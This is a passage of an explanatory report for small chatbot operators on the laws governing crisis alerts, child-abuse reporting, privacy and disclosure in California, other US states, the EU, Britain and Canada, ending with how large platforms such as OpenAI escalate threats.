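The bill required only that the moderator be an employee or agent of the operator, so the owner of the study companion could have done the job without any training. The *Bill Analysis* (2026) from the California Board of Behavioral Sciences, which licenses therapists, shows that staff asked Pellerin's office whether she would add minimum training, such as training in suicidal crisis response. They also asked what evidence supported the 72-hour window and whether she would set a time limit for the review. A committee of the board nevertheless recommended supporting the bill.

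According to the text in GovBuddy's *AB 1988* (2026), the original bill would have imposed an automatic 20-minute pause, with no moderator involved, on a user who repeated or escalated a crisis statement. An amendment on 14 April replaced this with the open-ended pause and human review. For a company with staff on duty around the clock, the change could mean a quicker and better-informed response. Under the same change, a student who wrote about suicide twice at 2 a.m. would have lost access to the study companion until its owner woke up.

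The bill's findings state that crisis-counselling research supports time-based pauses, but they cite no study. Even if a short pause helps, six hours of silence may not. The student would still have had 988's details on the screen but might not have called, and the chatbot couldn't have followed Kaveladze and colleagues' recommendation to keep talking to the student.

Waiting for a second statement would at least have reduced false alarms. In the earlier example, the better filter wrongly flags about 400 messages a week, and each student sends about nine messages in 72 hours. If errors were random, only three or four of those false flags would be followed by another from the same student within 72 hours. But real errors cluster, and a student writing an essay on Hamlet could trigger two in a minute.

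Pellerin herself thought the definition of a crisis expression might be too broad, according to the Assembly Committee on Health's *AB 1988* (2026). A trade association for broadband companies opposed the bill unless legislators narrowed the definition of a companion chatbot. The bill reached the Senate on 21 May, but Pellerin had three committee hearings cancelled in June, and the last action GovBuddy lists is the cancellation of the "final hearing" on 26 June. The bill almost certainly died when the two-year legislative session ended on 31 August, and a new bill would have to start from the beginning in 2027.

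### Adam's Law

Governor Gavin Newsom signed a different chatbot bill, SB 1119, on 10 September 2026. It is officially named Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, and most of its duties begin on 1 July. SB 243's crisis protocol stays in force for users of all ages.

Adam's Law uses the same definition of a companion chatbot as SB 243 but applies to anyone who makes one available to Californians. It exempts colleges that offer a chatbot solely for educational use, but not independent homework apps. An operator must either determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. Eichen and Leong explain that an app can usually rely on an age signal from the phone's operating system or app store. A website will need another method, and a checkbox for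 users to declare that they are adults would not be enough under the state's proposed regulations.

The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires a documented crisis protocol for children. If the operator determines that there is a "credible and imminent threat" that a child will attempt suicide or self-harm, it must do at least one of two things:

- notify the parent, if the child's account is linked to a parent's, unless this risks serious harm to the child. The operator must also tell the child that it is notifying the parent.
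- give the child a direct way to reach 988 or an equivalent helpline from their device.

Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*, reports that operators will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. The statute is less strict, because an operator can choose the helpline instead. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), a tougher earlier version would by default have notified a linked parent within 12 hours if the account showed a substantial risk of harm.

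Applying the words "credible and imminent" requires the kind of prediction that clinicians often get wrong. The owner of the study companion can largely avoid making it by showing every child who mentions suicide a button that calls or texts 988. That satisfies the second option at any hour, and a false alarm does the child very little harm. The law doesn't require a human to review the conversation, or require any training for a person who does.

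If the operator knows that a child has died or seriously harmed themselves because of conversations with the chatbot, a separate rule requires the operator to notify a parent "if practicable" and keep the relevant conversations for at least three years. This rule doesn't repeat the exception for cases where telling a parent could endanger the child, so an owner who suspects abuse at home should get legal advice before sending the notice.

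The law also covers alerts about the chatbot's own behaviour. Operators must take reasonable measures to stop it from encouraging a child to self-harm, develop disordered eating, hurt other people, or rely on it for emotional support. They must also give outsiders a way to report child-safety incidents, so they may start to receive alerts from parents and teachers as well as from software. But the law does not require them to tell the police or an intended victim when a child threatens someone.

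Other duties will take a small operator more time. By default, the chatbot must not use memories of past conversations, and children can use it for no more than one hour per session or two hours per day. Only a parent can change these settings. The operator must also document a risk assessment before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot. A new model from the provider could count as a substantial modification if it materially changes the chatbot's performance, so the operator may have to repeat the assessment whenever they switch models.

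Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and up to $15,000 for each intentional one. A negligent violation that affected 100 children could cost the operator up to $500,000. A child who suffers actual harm, or a parent acting for them, can also sue over violations of the main safety requirements, including the crisis protocol. Emotional harm qualifies only if it amounts to serious distress.

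The American Innovators Network, a lobby group for startups, objected that the bill would impose disproportionate costs on startups. Legislators made only one concession based on size, exempting companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue from the independent child-safety audits until 2032. The study companion would be exempt from the audits but would still need the crisis protocol, the parental controls and the risk assessment.

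WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) describes the other bills that Newsom signed in September, including AB 226 on children's data, AB 1709 on addictive features for users under 16, and AB 1405 and SB 813 on AI audits. As WilmerHale describes them, none specifies what an operator should do about a user in danger.

### Other American states

Nearly a dozen states now require companion chatbots to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm and connect the user to crisis resources, according to Hanson's *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots*. State attorneys general usually enforce these laws, but people can also sue in several states, including California, New Hampshire, Oregon and Washington. None of the laws sets a specific threshold for ending a conversation.

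Several statutes require "evidence-based methods" of detection without defining them. Hanson knows of no scalable and highly accurate method for predicting suicidal intent outside strict clinical settings. Connecticut's SB 5 will instead require operators to respond using "clinical best practices and expertise", which an untrained owner doesn't have. The owner can keep a record of why they chose a filter, how they tested it and which professional guidance they followed. Regulators don't have to accept this record, but it would be better evidence of compliance than a vendor's advertisement.

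New York's law on AI companions took effect on 5 November 2025. Epstein Becker Green's *Novel AI Laws Target Companion AI and Mental Health* explains that the law requires a protocol for identifying suicidal ideation. The protocol must include a referral to a crisis service. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, and small businesses are not exempt. The law defines companions more narrowly than California does, focusing on systems that simulate an ongoing human relationship with the user, so a homework app is less likely to be covered. The broadband association wanted California to copy this definition in AB 1988.

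Eichen and Leong report that Colorado's 2026 law requires age estimation for any publicly available conversational AI service, not just companions. The study companion could therefore fall outside New York's law and still have to estimate its users' ages in Colorado. Draft regulations suggest that largely the same methods will satisfy Colorado and California.

For an owner with users across the country, it would be simpler to offer everyone a crisis referral, publish the protocol and count the referrals than to write a separate protocol for each state. This meets the core requirements of these laws, though not every state's reporting and age rules.

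### Child sexual abuse material in the United States

Federal law (18 U.S.C. § 2258A) requires online service providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). These providers include services that let users send or receive electronic communications and services that offer the public computer storage or processing. A public chatbot that processes and stores students' messages probably qualifies, even if one person runs it. The law has no exemption for small businesses.

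The provider's duty begins when it has actual knowledge of facts that indicate an apparent offence, and it must report as soon as reasonably possible. The statute doesn't require anyone to search for such material. A text filter's score alone probably isn't actual knowledge, since the filter may have flagged an essay on *Lolita*, and the federal definition of child pornography covers only visual material. If the owner opens the upload and sees an abusive image, they clearly have to report it.

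A notice from the model provider may also give the owner the knowledge that triggers the duty to report. If OpenAI writes that a particular user uploaded such an image and that it has reported the user to NCMEC, the owner should still file a report. The statute puts the duty on each service that has the knowledge and makes no exception for cases another company has reported. The owner can also add the user's email address and IP address, which OpenAI lacks.

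Since 2024 the duty has also covered child sex trafficking and the enticement of children into illegal sexual activity. It may therefore apply when a fifteen-year-old writes that an adult is demanding nude photographs, even if no one has uploaded an image. An operator may also report an offence that someone is planning or about to commit, but doesn't have to.

A small service that knowingly and wilfully fails to report can face a fine of up to $600,000 the first time and $850,000 after that. Only services with at least 100 million monthly users face a higher maximum. An honest mistake about an ambiguous message wouldn't count as a knowing and wilful failure. The owner should report through NCMEC's CyberTipline and shouldn't forward the image to colleagues, because distributing it can be a crime.

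Other kinds of child abuse come under state law. Many states limit the duty to report to mandated reporters such as teachers, but some, including Texas and New Jersey, extend it to everyone who has reasonable cause to believe a child is being abused. An owner in Texas who reads a credible account of a student being beaten at home may therefore have to report it, even though no chatbot law requires it. How these rules apply when the owner and the child live in different states is less clear.

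### The European Union

The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring a trained person to oversee a system. Under Article 26, deployers of high-risk AI must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also report serious incidents to the system's provider and the authorities. Fines for breaches can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, with the lower amount as the cap for small businesses.

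Most small chatbots don't count as high-risk. The category depends mainly on what a system is for, and the Act lists uses such as hiring, credit scoring and law enforcement. General conversation isn't on the list, even though a user may reveal that they are in danger. The study companion could become high-risk if a school used it to grade students or decide their level of study. Systems that prioritise emergency calls are also on the list, but a filter that emails a chatbot's owner is probably too far from an emergency service to count.

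The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, the European Parliament and the Council agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for most listed uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The postponement doesn't cover the rule that people must be told they are talking to an AI system unless this is obvious. That duty falls on the system's provider. An owner who sells a chatbot under their own name may count as its provider, even though another company trained the model.

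The Digital Services Act is more relevant to an alert about violence. Article 18 requires hosting services to promptly inform the police or judicial authorities if they become aware of information that raises a suspicion of a crime threatening someone's life or safety, even if the crime hasn't happened yet. The Act's small-business exemptions don't apply to this article, and fines can reach 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

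Whether a chatbot is a hosting service is unsettled. The Act defines hosting as storing information that a user provides, at that user's request. A study companion that saves students' essays and past chats looks more like a host than one that deletes each conversation. The chatbot's own replies fit the definition poorly, because the user didn't provide them.

If Article 18 applies, the boy's message about Mr Harris would probably trigger it once the owner had read it. A student's message about suicide usually wouldn't, because attempting suicide isn't a crime in most of Europe. The Act imposes no general duty to monitor conversations. An owner with European users should report a specific threat after reading it, without waiting for courts to decide whether chatbots are hosts.

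### Britain and Canada

Britain's Online Safety Act applies to services of any size that have a significant number of British users or target the British market. It was written mainly for social media and search engines, but in November 2024 the regulator, Ofcom, explained that it also covers chatbots that let users share content with one another or that search several websites. A private homework chatbot may fall outside the Act, but adding a shared study group or a web search could bring it within scope.

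A service covered by the Act must assess the risk of illegal content and take proportionate steps against it. Services that children are likely to use have further duties. The Act also provides for reports of child sexual exploitation to the National Crime Agency. It contains no general duty to call the police about a suicidal or threatening user. Fines can reach £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In February 2026 the government said it would extend the illegal-content duties to all AI chatbots, which would remove the advantage of keeping the chat private.

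Canada has required internet services to report child sexual abuse material since 2011. A company that has reasonable grounds to believe someone is using its service to commit an offence involving this material must notify the police. The law covers companies that host content for the public, so it may apply to the operator of a chatbot that stores uploads.

Since the Tumbler Ridge shooting, Canadian politicians have also called for rules requiring AI companies to report threats of violence. Such a rule would apply to the study companion's operator only if it covered everyone who offers a chatbot, not just companies that train models. The threshold for reporting would matter just as much, because one person could manage a duty to report threats that name a target and a date, but not a duty to report anyone who "may be dangerous".

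The table gives the position for a small operator in December 2026.

| Law | Covers a small operator? | Trigger | Whom to tell | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | Yes, if it offers a companion chatbot, though perhaps not if it offers only one | A user expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm | The user, with a crisis referral | At least $1,000 per violation to an injured person who sues |
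| California AB 1988 (not enacted) | It would have, even with one chatbot | Two statements within 72 hours of intent to harm oneself or others | A human moderator | The same as SB 243 |
| Adam's Law (main duties from July 2027) | Yes, except for audits | A credible and imminent threat of a child's suicide or self-harm | A linked parent, or the child through direct access to a helpline | Up to $15,000 per child for each violation, plus private claims |
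| New York's AI companion law | Yes, but the definition is narrower | A user expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm | The user, with a crisis referral | Up to $15,000 a day |
| US law on child sexual abuse material | Probably | Actual knowledge of an apparent offence | NCMEC | Up to $600,000 for a first failure |
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules (from December 2027) | Only for listed uses, such as grading students | A serious incident | The system's provider and the authorities | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is lower for a small business |
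| EU Digital Services Act, Article 18 | Only if the chatbot counts as a hosting service | Suspicion of a crime that threatens life or safety | The police or judicial authorities | Up to 6% of turnover |
| UK Online Safety Act | If users can share content or the chatbot searches several websites | Risk of illegal content, or content harmful to children | The National Crime Agency, for child sexual exploitation | Up to £18 million or 10% of revenue |
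| Canada's law on child sexual abuse material | Possibly, if it hosts users' content | Reasonable grounds to believe someone is using the service for an offence | The police | Fines, with possible prison for an individual's repeat offences |

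## What an operator may read, keep and disclose

To get help to a student, the owner of the study companion has to read something private, find out who wrote it and tell somebody else. Privacy law rarely forbids this when a life is in danger. The law matters more in ordinary weeks, when the filter checks messages from all 20,000 students and the owner might open those of 200 who are fine.

### Scanning the messages

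HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, applies mainly to health-care providers, insurers and their contractors, so it normally doesn't cover a homework app. Some states protect health data that HIPAA doesn't cover. The *Washington My Health My Data Act* (2023) protects personal information that identifies someone's physical or mental health status, and it counts inferring such information as collecting it. If the filter flags a student's message as showing intent to self-harm and the software stores that flag with her user ID, the owner has probably collected health data about her.

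The Washington State Office of the Attorney General's *Protecting Washingtonians' Personal Health Data and Privacy* gives the example of a retailer that worked out a "pregnancy prediction score" from customers' purchases. The score was health data even though the purchases were not. Similarly, a guess about a student's state of mind can be health data even if it is drawn from a chat about algebra, which isn't.

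Washington's health data act lets a business collect health data with the person's consent, or as far as necessary to provide a service they asked for. A student who asked for help with algebra hasn't clearly asked for suicide detection, although the owner has a stronger case for collecting the data where a chatbot law requires detection. Accepting general terms of use doesn't count as consent, and sharing the data requires separate consent. The act covers small businesses, and both the state and individuals can sue. An owner with users in Washington should ask a lawyer in advance how the act's exemptions apply to emergencies.

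Hanson points out that Connecticut's privacy law also restricts inferred health data, while the new chatbot laws require operators to look for this kind of information. Nevada has strict consent rules too, according to *States Passing New Restrictions on Health Data Sharing* (Freeman, 2026). An owner can reduce the conflict by asking for consent on a separate screen at sign-up and storing as little as possible. For example, the software could show a crisis line as soon as the filter raises a flag, and keep the flag only if a person needs to review it.

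State wiretap laws are another reason to ask early. Californians have used their state's law to sue websites that let another company's software read their chats, and OpenAI's filter is such software. The owner should therefore tell students about the filter before they send their first message.

Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and Britain's version of it require a lawful basis for any use of personal data. An operator that uses health data must also meet one of a separate set of conditions. A self-harm flag on an identifiable student probably counts as health data.

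One lawful basis, called vital interests, covers uses of data that are necessary to save a life. But *Vital interests*, guidance from the ICO, the British data-protection regulator, says this basis is less likely to suit large-scale processing, so it is a poor justification for scanning 20,000 students to find 30.

Explicit consent is the obvious alternative, but students must have a real choice. The ICO's *What are the conditions for processing?* gives the example of a gym that only lets members in if they agree to facial recognition, and says their consent isn't valid. If an owner makes scanning compulsory, students' consent could be invalid for the same reason. British law also has a condition for safeguarding children and adults at risk, which doesn't always require consent and may fit a homework app better.

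### Opening a conversation and finding a name

American federal law does little to stop the owner of a service from reading messages stored on it. The GDPR requires the reading to be necessary and limited. A careful owner anywhere would start with the flagged message and a few on either side, which is usually enough to recognise a false alarm such as an essay on Hamlet. The owner would read further back only if the meaning was still unclear.

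The software can hide the student's name at this stage. The owner should look it up only after finding a reason to contact someone. Before giving the name to anyone, the owner should check that it belongs to the writer, because siblings may share a laptop and a parent may have paid for the account.

Some owners will know the student, because a new app often spreads through one school or town. An owner could open an alert and find a neighbour's daughter writing about her parents' divorce. In Britain, an employee who looks up a neighbour without the employer's permission may be committing a crime. A sole owner needs nobody's permission, so only the general data-protection rules apply. Hiding names removes some of the temptation to look. The software can also log each time someone opens a conversation or looks up a name, and why, and the owner can ask another developer to inspect the log occasionally.

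If the owner recognises a student who is in immediate danger, they should use what they know to help an ambulance find her. If they later see her mother at the school gate, they should not mention the messages.

### Telling someone in the United States

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 restricts what companies may reveal if they carry or store messages for the public. It is unclear whether the Act covers a small chatbot. Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, argues that it covers AI companies and that prompts and replies are the "contents" of communications. Courts have treated exchanges between a browser and a website as electronic communications for over 20 years, and a federal agent cited the Act in a warrant application for ChatGPT data. Lawyers on a panel described in Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* agreed that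 the Act probably covers many AI chatbots.

The argument is weaker for the study companion. A student's message can be an electronic communication without making its recipient a communications provider. In 2005 a federal court in New York held that the airline JetBlue did not become a provider by receiving customers' information through its website. The owner could say that students write to the study companion itself and don't use it to write to other people. The Congressional Research Service's *Stored Communications Act* notes that the law doesn't apply when the government seeks records from a party to the communication.

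In 2024, a California appeal court identified another reason a company can fall outside the Act, in a case about a man charged with murdering his brother. The ruling, published by California Courts, held that the Act does not cover Meta and Snap because they can access and use their customers' information for their own business. The state's supreme court agreed to review the decision. The EFF, a digital-rights group, has urged it to overturn the ruling, arguing that people can expect privacy even from a company able to read their messages. If the ruling stands, an owner who reads and analyses chats might also be outside the Act.

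The safest course is to assume that the Act applies, because it allows the most urgent call. Under section 2702, which FindLaw reproduces, a provider may disclose the contents of messages to a "governmental entity" if it believes in good faith that someone could die or be badly hurt and that the emergency is too urgent to wait. The danger can be to "any person", which includes the student herself and Mr Harris.

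A police force or a public 911 centre is a governmental entity, but the student's sister, a privately run crisis line and Mr Harris are not. As the table shows, the Act sets stricter rules for disclosing the student's words than for disclosing basic records such as her name or email address. The table covers only disclosures without a court order, and other privacy laws may be stricter.

| Recipient | What the user wrote | The user's name, email or IP address |
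|---|---|---|
| Police or a public 911 centre | In an emergency, or with the user's consent | In an emergency, or with the user's consent |
| NCMEC | With a CSAM report | With a CSAM report |
| A relative or trusted contact | With the user's consent | Allowed |
| A private crisis line | With the user's consent | Allowed |
| The target of a threat | With the user's consent | Allowed |

An owner who calls 988 for advice should therefore describe the problem in general terms, without quoting the student, unless the student has agreed. Warning Mr Harris is harder, because the Act's emergency exception doesn't cover telling him what the boy wrote, even though that might save his life. If it is Thursday and the police haven't responded, the owner can urge him to call them at once.

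Child abuse can also fall outside the exception, because a neglected student may be in no immediate danger of death or serious injury. Apart from reports to NCMEC, the Act has no specific exception for child-abuse reports. If state law requires the owner to report and the student hasn't agreed, the owner needs legal advice on how the two laws interact.

Under the emergency exception, a provider "may" disclose, so an owner who doesn't disclose isn't breaking this Act. Any duty to disclose has to come from another law or a promise the owner has made. In *Installing a Content Patch in the Stored Communications Act*, Pell and Salgado (2026) want Congress to make it clearer that the key exceptions permit disclosure but don't require it.

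The owner can also use this freedom to check who is asking. Criminals have posed as police officers with urgent requests to get personal data from technology companies. If someone emails to demand a student's address, the owner should call the police force the sender claims to be from, on its published number, before replying. Once the emergency is over, officers who want the rest of the student's chats should get a warrant. Pfefferkorn notes that OpenAI's policy requires a warrant or its equivalent.

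### Telling someone in Britain, the EU or Canada

Under the GDPR, the vital-interests condition for health data applies only if the person is physically or legally incapable of consenting. In the typical case, someone is unconscious and a colleague tells the ambulance crew about an allergy. The ICO says an organization can't rely on vital interests if a person who is able to consent refuses. Read literally, this means that an owner who asks a suicidal adult for permission to call an ambulance, and gets a clear "no", can't use this condition to share the person's health data.

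The regulator's advice for emergencies is more relaxed. In an example from the ICO's *Information Sharing in Mental Health Emergencies at Work* (2024), a worker tells a manager that they intend to act on suicidal thoughts, and the manager relies on the vital interests basis to inform the emergency services. The same guidance says that this basis isn't available if the worker can consent, but it doesn't explain why it applies to a worker who is conscious and talking. Perhaps the ICO thinks a severe crisis can leave a person unable to consent.

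Its practical advice is clearer. Employers "will not get in trouble" for sharing necessary and proportionate information with emergency services to reduce a risk of serious harm. The ICO's *Data sharing in an urgent situation or in an emergency* gives similar advice to organizations in general, and adds that withholding information may do more harm than sharing it.

An owner in Britain has a stronger legal position when the student is a child. The ICO's *Safeguarding condition* describes a lawful basis for using personal information to protect anyone under 18. Unlike the ordinary "legitimate interests" basis, this basis doesn't require the organization to weigh its interests against the child's. It also covers adults who need care and support and can't protect themselves from harm as a result, but not every suicidal adult will meet that description.

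Health data still needs its own legal condition. The British safeguarding condition can apply without the child's consent if asking for it would put the child at risk. The owner must have a written policy to use this condition, so a one-page policy is worth writing before the first alert arrives.

Despite its broad name, the ICO's *Emergencies condition* covers events such as extreme weather and cyber-attacks, not a single person's crisis. For the boy who threatens Mr Harris, crime prevention is a better fit, and the ICO's *Recognised legitimate interest* (2026) lists it as a separate purpose. The ICO's *Vital interests compatibility condition* confirms that an organization can reuse information it already holds if this is necessary to protect someone's life. In that case, an owner can give an ambulance crew an address collected for billing.

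The EU has the same vital-interests rules as Britain but not its new safeguarding basis, so what an operator may do there depends largely on each country's child-protection law. Where the Digital Services Act requires a report to the police, that duty is the lawful basis for making the report.

Canada's federal privacy law lets a business disclose information without consent to a person who needs it because of an emergency that threatens someone's life, health or security. The recipient can be a relative or Mr Harris. The business must then tell the person whose information it disclosed, in writing and without delay.

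### How much to say

American and British rules both limit what the owner may share, even in an emergency. The Stored Communications Act's exception covers only communications "relating to the emergency", and the ICO asks that sharing be "necessary and proportionate". For each detail, the owner can ask whether knowing it would change what the recipient does.

Suppose a 19-year-old student in Fresno, Maya Torres, writes late at night that she is about to kill herself. The owner should phone the emergency services, and could read out something like this:

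> I run a homework chatbot called Study Companion, and I'm calling about a user in Fresno. At 11:42 tonight she wrote, "I'm going to end my life tonight." The account is in the name of Maya Torres, aged 19. The billing address is 14 Alder Street, Fresno, and she wrote that she was at home alone. I haven't spoken to her. I don't know whether she has hurt herself or whether there is a weapon in the house. The chatbot has given her the 988 number. You can reach me on this number all night.

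The dispatcher learns where to send help, how old the information is and what the owner doesn't know. The owner leaves out that Maya failed a chemistry exam, is gay and has fallen out with her brother Daniel, because none of this will help a crew find her. If Maya had written that she had already taken something, the owner would tell the dispatcher.

Maya named Daniel as her trusted contact when she signed up, before they fell out. The message to him can be much shorter:

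> Hello Daniel. Maya named you as her emergency contact on Study Companion. I'm seriously worried about her safety tonight and have asked the Fresno police to check on her. Please try to reach her now. You can call the police on 555-0142 and mention Maya's name.

This follows an example in the ICO's workplace guidance, in which a manager gives the emergency services the full details but tells the worker's emergency contact only about the concern, which services are involved and how to reach those services. An employer often doesn't know how a worker gets on with their emergency contact, and the owner knows even less about Maya and Daniel.

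The short message doesn't tell Daniel that Maya mentioned suicide. If he knew, he might ask her about it directly. OpenAI's Trusted Contact message does tell the contact that the user mentioned suicide. The owner can ask users at sign-up whether their contact may be told the reason for an alert.

### Keeping a record

After the call, the owner should write down what the alert said, when they read it, whom they told, exactly what they disclosed and why. The ICO accepts that an organization may have to make this record after the event. The South Korean lawyer 정 (2026) argues in *오픈AI의 총기폭력 계정 정지, 신고는 안 했는데⋯*, a column on the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits, that companies face a negligence claim if they don't report and a privacy claim if they do. 정 recommends recording the reasons for a decision, and who approved it, in a form that nobody can change later. A sole owner can get close to this by emailing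 a dated note to themselves or their lawyer.

An owner who decides not to call anyone should make a note too. The ICO gives the example of a hairdresser who records a client's allergy test result to show that they took proper care. A short note that a flagged message was an essay on Hamlet serves the same purpose, and the owner doesn't need to keep the essay.

Few laws set how long to keep these records. American law requires a service that reports CSAM to NCMEC to preserve the reported material for a year, and Adam's Law requires three years for conversations linked to a child's death or serious injury. For everything else, the owner has to choose a period and publish it. Thirty days seems reasonable for a false alert, because it leaves time to notice whether the same student raises a second one. The owner should keep a note of a call to the police until the time limit for legal claims has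 passed, which may be many years if the student is a child.

Students can ask for earlier deletion. In Washington, the owner must then delete the health data from backups too, and pass the request on to anyone who received the data. The GDPR allows an owner to refuse if they need the data to defend a legal claim. The model provider may still have a copy after the owner deletes theirs.

It is still better to keep too little than too much. A leak of records about students in crisis would be terrible, as one American school district learned when it accidentally released students' records.

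### If the report turns out to be wrong

An owner who reports an emergency honestly but mistakenly has considerable protection. The Stored Communications Act permits emergency disclosures based on a good-faith belief that the danger is real, even if that belief is wrong, and relying in good faith on one of the Act's permissions is a complete defence to a claim under it. Every American state gives some immunity to people who report suspected child abuse in good faith. Federal law also shields services from most claims over their reports to NCMEC, unless the service acted maliciously or recklessly. Honest reports to the police usually have some protection against defamation claims.

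These protections don't cover someone who invents a danger, and may not cover someone who reports one recklessly. An owner who called the police because of a filter's score, without reading the message, would find it harder to show that they honestly believed there was an emergency. An owner who quotes the student's words and admits to any uncertainty protects themselves as well as the student.

In Britain, the ICO's *Sharing personal data in an emergency*, written for universities and colleges, says that the regulator does not seek to penalise organizations that act in good faith and in the public interest in an emergency. That should reassure an owner about fines, but a student could still sue for compensation. An owner who shared only what was necessary would have a good defence.

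### Should privacy give way early?

Some people think the owner should disclose as soon as a life might be at stake, because confidentiality matters little if the student dies. Guidance from England's health department (DHSC) leans this way for children. *Information sharing and suicide prevention* says practitioners should disclose information about a child if this is necessary to protect the child from a risk of death or serious harm.

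Others reply that early disclosure could also lead to deaths. Many people tell a chatbot about suicidal thoughts because they believe nobody else will find out. If they expect the police to come to their door, they may say nothing, and the chatbot then can't point them to help.

There is some evidence that people disclose more when promised confidentiality, though it comes from studies of doctors and therapists. In a trial published in 1997, Carol Ford and her colleagues played recordings of a doctor's appointment to 562 high-school students in California. Among those who heard the doctor promise confidentiality, 46.5% said they would be willing to disclose sensitive information, compared with 39% of those who heard no promise. Among those who heard an unconditional promise, 72% said they would return for another visit, compared with 62% of those who heard the doctor explain its limits. The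 students were imagining an appointment, so they might behave differently at a real one.

In a 2014 study, the economist Griffin Edwards estimated that American state laws requiring therapists to warn potential victims increased homicides by 5%, perhaps because dangerous patients avoided treatment or therapists avoided dangerous patients. The estimate depends on comparisons between states that may have differed in other ways, but it at least shows that a duty to warn could backfire.

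Suppose a warning about disclosure discouraged the study companion's students as much as the doctor's caveat discouraged Ford's. The share of Ford's students willing to return fell by about one in seven. A similar fall would keep away roughly four of the 30 students who write about suicide in a week, and those four would never see the chatbot's crisis message. The owner would have to weigh that loss against the number of students whom emergency services reached in time because of a report. That number could be zero in most weeks, because the owner has only an email address for most students.

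This is a reason to disclose rarely, and only when the danger is specific and responders can find the person. Under a similar New York University proposal on violence, summarised by the Social Science Research Council, companies would publish and follow a policy for escalating threats, with privacy protections and no general duty to monitor.

It isn't a reason to hide the practice from users. Under the GDPR the owner has to tell them how it uses their data, and Hunton's *UK ICO Publishes Guidance on Recognized Legitimate Interest Basis* notes that Britain's new lawful basis also comes with a right to object. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can treat a broken privacy promise as a deceptive practice, so a homework app that may call the police shouldn't advertise its chats as completely private. A notice for the study companion could say:

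> Software checks your messages for signs of danger. A person may read a flagged message, but often not until the next day, and may miss it. If we believe someone's life is at risk, we may tell the emergency services. We will contact a friend or relative only if you have named them or the law requires it.

Students should see this before their first message. They are unlikely to remember it months later, so the chatbot should give the same answer if a student asks who will see her messages.

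## How online platforms escalate threats and crises

A large platform splits the study companion owner's job into smaller decisions and assigns them to different people. These staff, usually called trust and safety teams, tend to organise the work in four levels.

| Level | What it decides | Possible results |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic flag | Does a person need to see this? | Ignore it, block it or send it to a reviewer |
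| Front-line reviewer | Does it break a rule, or might someone be in danger? | Dismiss it, ban the user or pass it up |
| Specialist | How serious is the danger, and how soon? | Close the case or recommend telling someone |
| Legal or police liaison | Whom may the company tell, and what may it disclose? | Contact the police, a parent or another body |

On a large platform, software would flag the boy's threat against Mr Harris, and a front-line reviewer would notice that it names a person and a day. A specialist would read his earlier conversations for signs of planning. A police liaison would work out which force covers his town and what the company may tell it. Anyone who was unsure could refer the case to someone more senior, whereas the study companion's owner makes all of these decisions alone.

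### How OpenAI reviews a conversation

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company flags and reviews ChatGPT accounts and conversations. The company's automated tools include classifiers, blocklists and hash matching, which compares an uploaded file with the digital fingerprints of known illegal images. When these tools flag an account or conversation, a trained reviewer examines the surrounding conversation and the user's behavior over time. The reviewer can dismiss the case, escalate it or act against the account.

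Staff investigate a small share of cases more deeply, rating the risk against structured criteria. Mental-health and behavioural experts help with the difficult ones. If OpenAI concludes that there is an imminent and credible risk of harm to other people, it notifies the police. It doesn't list its criteria, but says that a user need not have mentioned a target, a means and a time.

The study companion's owner would find that flexibility hard to copy. When a message gives no date, an OpenAI reviewer can look for signs of planning in the user's other chats, but the owner may have only one evening's conversation.

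Platforms put a lot of effort into the first level of filtering because a poor filter wastes the time of everyone at the levels above. In November 2026 OpenAI released a new image classifier for CSAM, free to organizations it has vetted. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) gives OpenAI's estimate that the tool would flag 48% fewer images for reviewers to check than the company's existing one and still find about as many abusive ones. At fal, a company that hosts image-generating models, reviewers confirmed 72% of the tool's high-confidence flags as previously unknown CSAM. These figures come from OpenAI and its early partners. A small operator that passes the vetting could still gain a lot, because OpenAI's ordinary filter can't check images for this kind of abuse.

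Platforms now make some safety decisions without waiting for a person. ChatGPT interrupts people who look for abusive material, points them to help and pauses their access for 24 hours. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it will also be able to end a chat in which someone is fixating on violence, and that OpenAI may pause the account if this happens several times. An automatic rule can act while the study companion's owner is asleep, but once it ends the chat, the chatbot can't ask the boy what is going on.

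### A referral in Florida

In March 2026 a 25-year-old financial analyst in Florida began telling ChatGPT about a breakup, and his messages turned into threats to kill his former girlfriend. Huxiu's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026) recounts that OpenAI's software flagged the conversations and the company's reviewers read them. OpenAI then reported him to the FBI, which passed the records to the county sheriff about six days before his arrest in May.

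OpenAI reported a Florida man to police after he described to ChatGPT a plan to kill his ex-girlfriend, according to iFeng's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), which summarises a USA Today report. The sheriff's office received two months of his messages, and an officer who read them thought they showed rehearsal and planning, not just vague venting. Officers then visited the woman to check that she was safe. She told them that he had kept contacting her from new numbers, and she had saved many of the messages. In August he pleaded guilty to three felonies and received eight years' probation.

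OpenAI couldn't have visited the woman, seen what the man had sent her, or checked what he claimed about himself. He had told ChatGPT that he had bought several guns, but his lawyer later said he owned none (박, 2026, *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포*). The police could investigate because they had a name and an intended victim, which the owner of a homework app often won't have.

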